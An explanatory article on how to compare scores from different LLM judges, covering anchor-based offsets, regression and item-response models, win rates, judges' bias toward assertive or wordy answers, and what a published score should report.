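In an invented example, one team reports that system X averages 7.8 out of 10 with judge A, and another reports that system Y averages 7.1 with judge B. The teams then have both judges score the same anchor texts, and A is 1.2 points more lenient on average. On B's scale, X would therefore score about 7.8 − 1.2 = 6.6, half a point below Y, although its reported score was 0.7 points higher.

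The ranking reverses if judge A is more lenient by over 0.7 points, so the teams only need to know whether the true offset is above 0.7. Finding out can still take many anchors. If the gap between the judges varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 20 anchors give the average gap a standard error of 1.5/√20, or 0.34 points. The 95% interval for the offset then runs from about 0.5 to 1.9, and at the lower end system X is still ahead. With 100 anchors, the interval narrows to between 0.9 and 1.5, and X is behind throughout. The two systems must also have answered the same questions, because correcting for the judge does not correct for one system having had easier questions.

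### When one offset is enough

Subtracting 1.2 from every score assumes that A is more lenient than B by the same amount on every text. Converting X's average alone requires only that the average gap between A and B be the same on X's answers as on the anchors. The teams can check this only by having B score some of X's answers, and if B can score all of them, they don't need the correction.

The assumption fails if the gap depends on quality. Suppose A is much more lenient than B on weak texts and only slightly more lenient on strong ones:

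| Anchor texts | A's average | B's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Middling | 6.8 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Strong | 8.2 | 7.8 | 0.4 |

The average gap is still 1.2. But X's 7.8 from A is about 71% of the way from A's average for middling texts to its average for strong ones. The same point between B's averages of 5.6 and 7.8 is about 7.2, so X is slightly ahead of Y after all, provided most of X's answers score near its average. The essay judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* often differed from the human markers in this way.

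The offset can also change with the task, as it did between the two Qwen versions that Zhang and Yang compared. If the anchors are essays but X and Y write code, A might be only 0.5 points more lenient on the code, and X would then lead with 7.3. Anchors therefore need to resemble the graded answers in task and quality.

### Estimating graders, systems and questions together

A regression can estimate the judges' offsets and the quality of the systems at the same time, and test whether one offset per judge is enough. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, developed a framework for this at the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. One of its models predicts the chance that a score is at most $j$:

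$$\log\frac{P(\text{score} \le j)}{P(\text{score} > j)} = c_j - \phi$$

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{system}} + \beta_{\text{item}} + \beta_{\text{grader, item}}$$

Here $\phi$ is an answer's position on a hidden continuous scale, and the cutpoints $c_j$ divide that scale into the possible scores. The first term, $\beta_0$, is the overall average. The next three are the grader's leniency, the quality of the system that wrote the answer, and how easily the question (the item) earns high scores. The last term is an interaction, the extra leniency a grader shows on a particular question. Each grader needs only one offset on the hidden scale if the interactions are all close to zero, but the offset depends on the question if they are large.

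A constant offset on the hidden scale doesn't shift every score by the same number of points. On a scale from 1 to 5 with cutpoints at −3, −1, 1 and 3, an answer with $\phi = 0$ gets an average score of 3.0, and a judge more lenient by 2 units would give it 3.95. For a good answer with $\phi = 4$, the same leniency raises the average only from 4.68 to 4.94, because scores can't go above 5. Subtracting a fixed number of points can therefore fail even when a judge's severity is perfectly steady, so a model of this kind is useful when many scores lie near the maximum.

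The framework can also show why graders disagree. Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement measure Lee and colleagues used to compare scoring ranges, drops sharply when one grader is consistently more severe. Suppose grader A scores four answers 7, 8, 7 and 8, and grader B scores them 3, 4, 3 and 4. Both put the answers in the same order, but alpha for numerical scores is −0.65, because A's and B's scores for the same answer are further apart than two scores picked at random usually are. Subtracting 4 from each of A's scores raises alpha to 1.

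Dubois and colleagues simulated two systems that each answer four questions 25 times, with human and LLM graders scoring every answer. Alpha was below zero. In the fitted regression, human graders gave higher scores than LLM graders throughout, while the interactions between graders and questions were small and uncertain. The researchers then removed each grader's offset from $\phi$, generated new scores from the model and recalculated alpha. Alpha rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from differences in the graders' severity. All the data in the paper are simulated, so the analysis demonstrates the method but provides no evidence about real judges.

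The regression also gives an interval for each offset, which helps in deciding whether two graders are interchangeable. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating a difference as negligible if its whole interval lies between −0.18 and 0.18 on the hidden scale.

None of this makes the original comparison valid if judge A graded only system X and judge B graded only system Y. The scores then reveal only the sum of each judge's leniency and its system's quality, and any way of dividing that sum fits the data equally well. The Bayesian version of the regression, which Dubois and colleagues use, would still return an answer, but the division between judge and system would come entirely from its prior assumptions about each term. Shared anchors solve the problem by having both judges grade some of the same texts.

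### Converting each judge to a human scale

If the judges have no texts in common, each team can instead convert its own judge's scores to a human scale. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that people and the judge each form a hidden rating of an answer, and that the two are related by

$$Z_{\text{judge}} = \beta Z_{\text{human}} + \gamma_1 F_1 + \gamma_2 F_2 + \dots$$

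The $F$s are measurable features of the answer, such as its length or how much bold text it contains. Each $\gamma$ is the amount by which the judge's rating departs from the human one for each unit of that feature, and $\beta$ allows the judge to stretch or compress differences in quality. People and the judge each have their own cutpoints for turning ratings into scores, so they can also differ in severity. The fitting takes three steps:

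1. Find the probability that the judge gives each possible score, either from its token probabilities or by having it score the same answer many times. Maia Polo and colleagues used 50 samples when the judge explained its score first.
2. Find the hidden ratings and cutpoints that best reproduce those probabilities.
3. Use the judge's ratings and the features to predict human scores on a labelled sample, which gives $\beta$, the $\gamma$s and the human cutpoints.

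The method needs only a small number of human scores. The researchers tested it without the features, using 20 to 320 labelled examples and six judges. On both BiGGen Bench and Chatbot Arena, the corrected judgments predicted human ratings better than the raw ones. Two teams could each correct their own judge this way and compare the results, as long as their human graders applied the same standard.

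In the model that includes the features, all six judges rated long answers lower than people did on both datasets, after allowing for the other features. On Chatbot Arena, they also gave less credit than people did for creativity and more for bold text. These are associations, so something else about long answers might explain the lower ratings. Even so, if X writes longer answers than Y, an offset estimated on anchors of ordinary length won't fit X's answers.

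Maia Polo and colleagues tested whether the method finds real biases by introducing some themselves. They first subtracted a known amount from the judge's hidden rating for bold text, headers or lists, and the method recovered each amount exactly. This mostly checked the arithmetic, because the planted bias has the same form as the model. In a harder test, they told GPT-4o-mini to mark answers down for one feature at a time. When they told it to penalise headers, the estimate was −1.01 for headers, with a standard error of 0.71, but −3.06 for lists. The method detected a strong bias but attributed most of it to lists. The researchers think GPT-4o-mini did penalise lists, but the experiment can't confirm that.

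Maia Polo and colleagues also simulated data in which the judge's rating depended nonlinearly on the features. With moderate nonlinearity, the $\gamma$s stayed accurate, but the recovered human ratings were off by an average of 0.34, about a third of their standard deviation. They consider this error less important than the accuracy of the $\gamma$s, but it matters to anyone converting scores, because the human ratings are the result they need.

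### Checking whether a conversion can work

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a model that helps to decide whether rescaling a judge is worth attempting. Item response theory is the family of exam models that includes the Rasch model from the essay audit. In this version, the probability that a judge gives an answer at least the score $k$ is

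$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta - \beta_{pk})}}$$

where $\theta$ is the quality of the answer and $p$ is the version of the prompt. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which the judge is equally likely to score above or below that line, and $\alpha_p$ measures how sharply the prompt separates good answers from bad ones. The judge scores every answer with four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. These play the part of four exam questions that measure the same student.

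The first stage needs no human scores. For each version of the prompt, it measures how much $\theta$ varies among answers that got the same score and checks that this spread is similar for all four versions. It also checks how much of the variance in the estimates of $\theta$ reflects differences between answers rather than estimation error. None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o, for example, passed on the relevance, consistency and fluency of news summaries but failed on coherence because its results changed too much with the wording of the prompt.

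The second stage compares the judge's $\theta$ with human scores. For the coherence of summaries, $\theta$ rose with the human score for every judge, although at different rates. Choi and colleagues conclude that judges and people were measuring the same quality on different scales, so rescaling may partly help. For the visual quality of edited images, $\theta$ levelled off or even fell as the human score rose. Rescaling that keeps the judge's order can't correct that. Agreement on text was also limited, with correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.5 between individual judge and human scores.

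The method can't estimate the offset, because Choi and colleagues fit each judge separately and fix the average of $\theta$ at 0. If a judge lowered all its scores by one point without reaching the bottom of the scale, the same answers would still share a score, so every $\theta$ would stay the same. The paper treats some differences between the judge's and the human distributions of $\theta$ as signs of leniency, but a constant difference in severity could not produce them. A team would still need anchors or human scores to find out how far to move the scores.

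### Having one judge compare both answers

If the same judge scores X's and Y's answers, subtracting one score from the other cancels out the judge's overall severity. If the judge only picks the better answer, there is no absolute scale. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues for reporting a win rate, the share of prompts on which X's answer beats Y's, with ties counting as half. A win rate of 65% is easy to interpret, and its meaning doesn't change if the judge's scale shifts or bunches up near the top.

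Sood's method can use direct comparisons or the difference, $z$, between two pointwise scores. A more trusted and expensive grader judges a small sample of the pairs, and a curve fitted to that sample converts each difference into a probability that X wins:

$$m(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-bz}}$$

The estimated win rate is the average of these probabilities over all the prompts. In Sood's data, where scores run from 0 to 1, the fitted $b$ was 4.26, so a lead of 0.05 means a 55% chance of winning and a lead of 0.2 means a 70% chance.

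Sood compared the scores that GPT-4.1-nano, a cheap OpenAI model, and GPT-5, the trusted reference, gave to 480 chatbot answers. The scores had a correlation of only 0.39, partly because GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of the answers exactly 0.85. When GPT-4.1-nano scored one answer in a pair higher than the other, GPT-5 agreed about which was better 73.6% of the time. Sood concludes that the cheap judge is better at ordering answers than at measuring their quality.

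The contrast between the 73.6% and the correlation of 0.39 is weaker than it looks, because both come from the same pointwise scores. The 73.6% leaves out ties, which make up about 40% of the pairs. Counting each tie as half correct lowers it to 64.1%. For normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.39 already implies that about 63% of pairs are in the right order, so the pairwise analysis adds little to the correlation.

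In a smaller test that compared answers to the same prompt, the cheap judge was right in 22 of the 26 cases where it didn't tie. It was right in all 18 cases that involved a system deliberately set up to be unhelpful, but in only four of the other eight, which is no better than guessing. Sood's analysis supports using a win rate when absolute scores have no clear meaning, but it doesn't test whether a judge does better when it sees both answers side by side.

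Nobody can calculate a win rate from two published averages, because one judge must see both systems' answers. Sood also notes that a win rate doesn't distinguish narrow wins from large ones, and can't show whether a system meets an absolute safety standard. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) focus on pointwise scoring because many open-ended tasks provide no second answer to compare. They tested five pointwise judge setups on four sets of expert-graded answers. The simplest setup, a single rubric, was the most accurate and the cheapest.

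### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

Comparing answers directly can also make a judge easier to distract. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and recorded which one each judge preferred. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and the judge evaluated the answers again. The table shows how often the rewritten answer won, averaged over the three styles.

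| Judge | Scoring each answer separately | Comparing the two |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

The larger judges did no better than the small ones. Some of the rewritten answers may really have been better. MT-Bench questions are open-ended, and the study had no objective way to check. That could explain some of the changed verdicts, but it doesn't easily explain why three to four times as many verdicts changed under direct comparison as under separate scoring.

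A second test used a more objective standard of quality. The judges had to assess only whether answers followed formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and software had already confirmed that both answers in each pair followed them all. The correct verdict was therefore always a tie. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, they gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. In direct comparisons, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed it.

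Separate scores may be stable partly because they distinguish poorly between answers. A judge that gives nearly every answer a 7 will rarely change its score because of a confident tone or a real difference in quality. Whether to use separate scores or pairwise comparisons depends on the texts. When most pairs are close in quality, a pairwise judge can pick a winner based on an irrelevant difference in style, while a pointwise judge may miss small but real differences. The high reliability of pairwise judging doesn't rule out the influence of style, since a judge that always preferred the more assertive answer would be perfectly reliable.

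### Agreement and validity

Most of the corrections above make a judge agree with another judge or with people, but agreement doesn't prove that a score measures quality. Two judges that give every text a 7 agree perfectly, and a judge could pass the first stage of Choi and colleagues' test by consistently rewarding length.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict after an edit that doesn't affect the quality being judged, and change it after an edit that does. They measure the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, $S$, and the share of meaningful edits that change it, $R$. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an $S$ of 0 and an $R$ of 1. Most research on the reliability of judges tests only whether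 verdicts stay the same after harmless edits, so it can't show whether they change after meaningful ones.

The test concerned whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others strengthened it, for example by removing "may" from "may improve performance". The harmless edits changed the formatting, the word order or the level of formality. Three people who didn't know which sentence had been edited decided whether each edit made the claim go too far. This left 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones.

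Seven judges graded the sentences, and the researchers set a threshold for each judge so that at least 90% of the harmless edits left its verdict unchanged. On average, verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of harmless edits ($S$ = 0.945) but changed for only 31.9% of meaningful ones ($R$ = 0.319). They changed for 38% of the edits that widened a claim, 26% of those that strengthened it, and 21% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge, with an $R$ of 0.561, but also the least consistent, repeating its own grade 41% of the time.

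The threshold accounts for some of the misses, because a change may have shifted a judge's grade by too little to cross it. The results cover only one criterion, so they don't show how many real differences judges miss in essays or code.

Agreement with human labels can mislead too. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. These predictors picked the answer people had preferred in 67.4% of MT-Bench pairs, where guessing would be right half the time. They also matched 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench. Its makers had tried to stop judges from succeeding by choosing the longer answer, but always choosing the shorter one is right 59.7% of the time. A judge that agrees with such labels two times in three may therefore be relying only on surface features. It may also be that people prefer longer answers, or that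 better answers tend to be longer, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations.

Length shows why it matters what a judge is compared with. Tripathi and colleagues found that making an answer wordier often led a judge to favor it, while Maia Polo and colleagues found that judges gave long answers less credit than people did. Both can be true if judges favor long answers but people favor them more. Correcting the judge to match people would then strengthen its preference for long answers, which helps only if the aim is to predict human votes.

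Judges tend to be wrong about the same texts, so adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. A better check is to include anchor texts that differ in one known respect. The clean and flawed proposals in Zhang and Yang's 200-call audit are a rough version of this. Pairs of texts that differ by a single deliberate error would be more precise, because they would show which errors the judge detects.

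### What a published score must state

A published average of 7.8 means little to another team unless they know how the judge produced it. A report should state the original scale even if the score has been converted to a percentage, because *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* found that judges' agreement with people varied with the grading range. The table lists the details another team needs.

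| What to publish | What another team can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the judge, its settings, and whether it reasoned before scoring | Run the same judge, or notice that it is no longer available |
| The full prompt, the rubric, and the range or labels | Repeat the grading, and see how much the judge had to decide for itself |
| Any rule for converting labels or combining several marks | Recalculate the average with a different rule |
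| How many texts the judge graded and how many replies the software couldn't read | Check that both averages cover the same questions |
| How many texts got each score | See whether the scores still separate good texts from bad ones |
| The repeat baseline | Judge whether a small difference could be noise |
| The judge's score for every text in a public anchor set | Estimate the offset, its uncertainty, and whether it varies with quality |
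| Who gave any human scores, and how closely they agreed with one another | Decide whether two human scales are the same |

Chen and colleagues also ask researchers who claim that a judge is accurate to report how well a predictor that uses only surface features does on the same labels, and to test the judge with both harmless and meaningful edits. Without the predictor's score, readers can't tell whether 70% agreement is better than surface features alone would achieve.

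Publishing the graded answers is more useful than anything in the table, because another team can then score them with its own judge or have one judge compare both systems directly. If the first team had released X's answers, the second could have used judge B to score both X's and Y's, and neither team would have needed to estimate how lenient judge A is. They would still have to show that B's scores measure quality.
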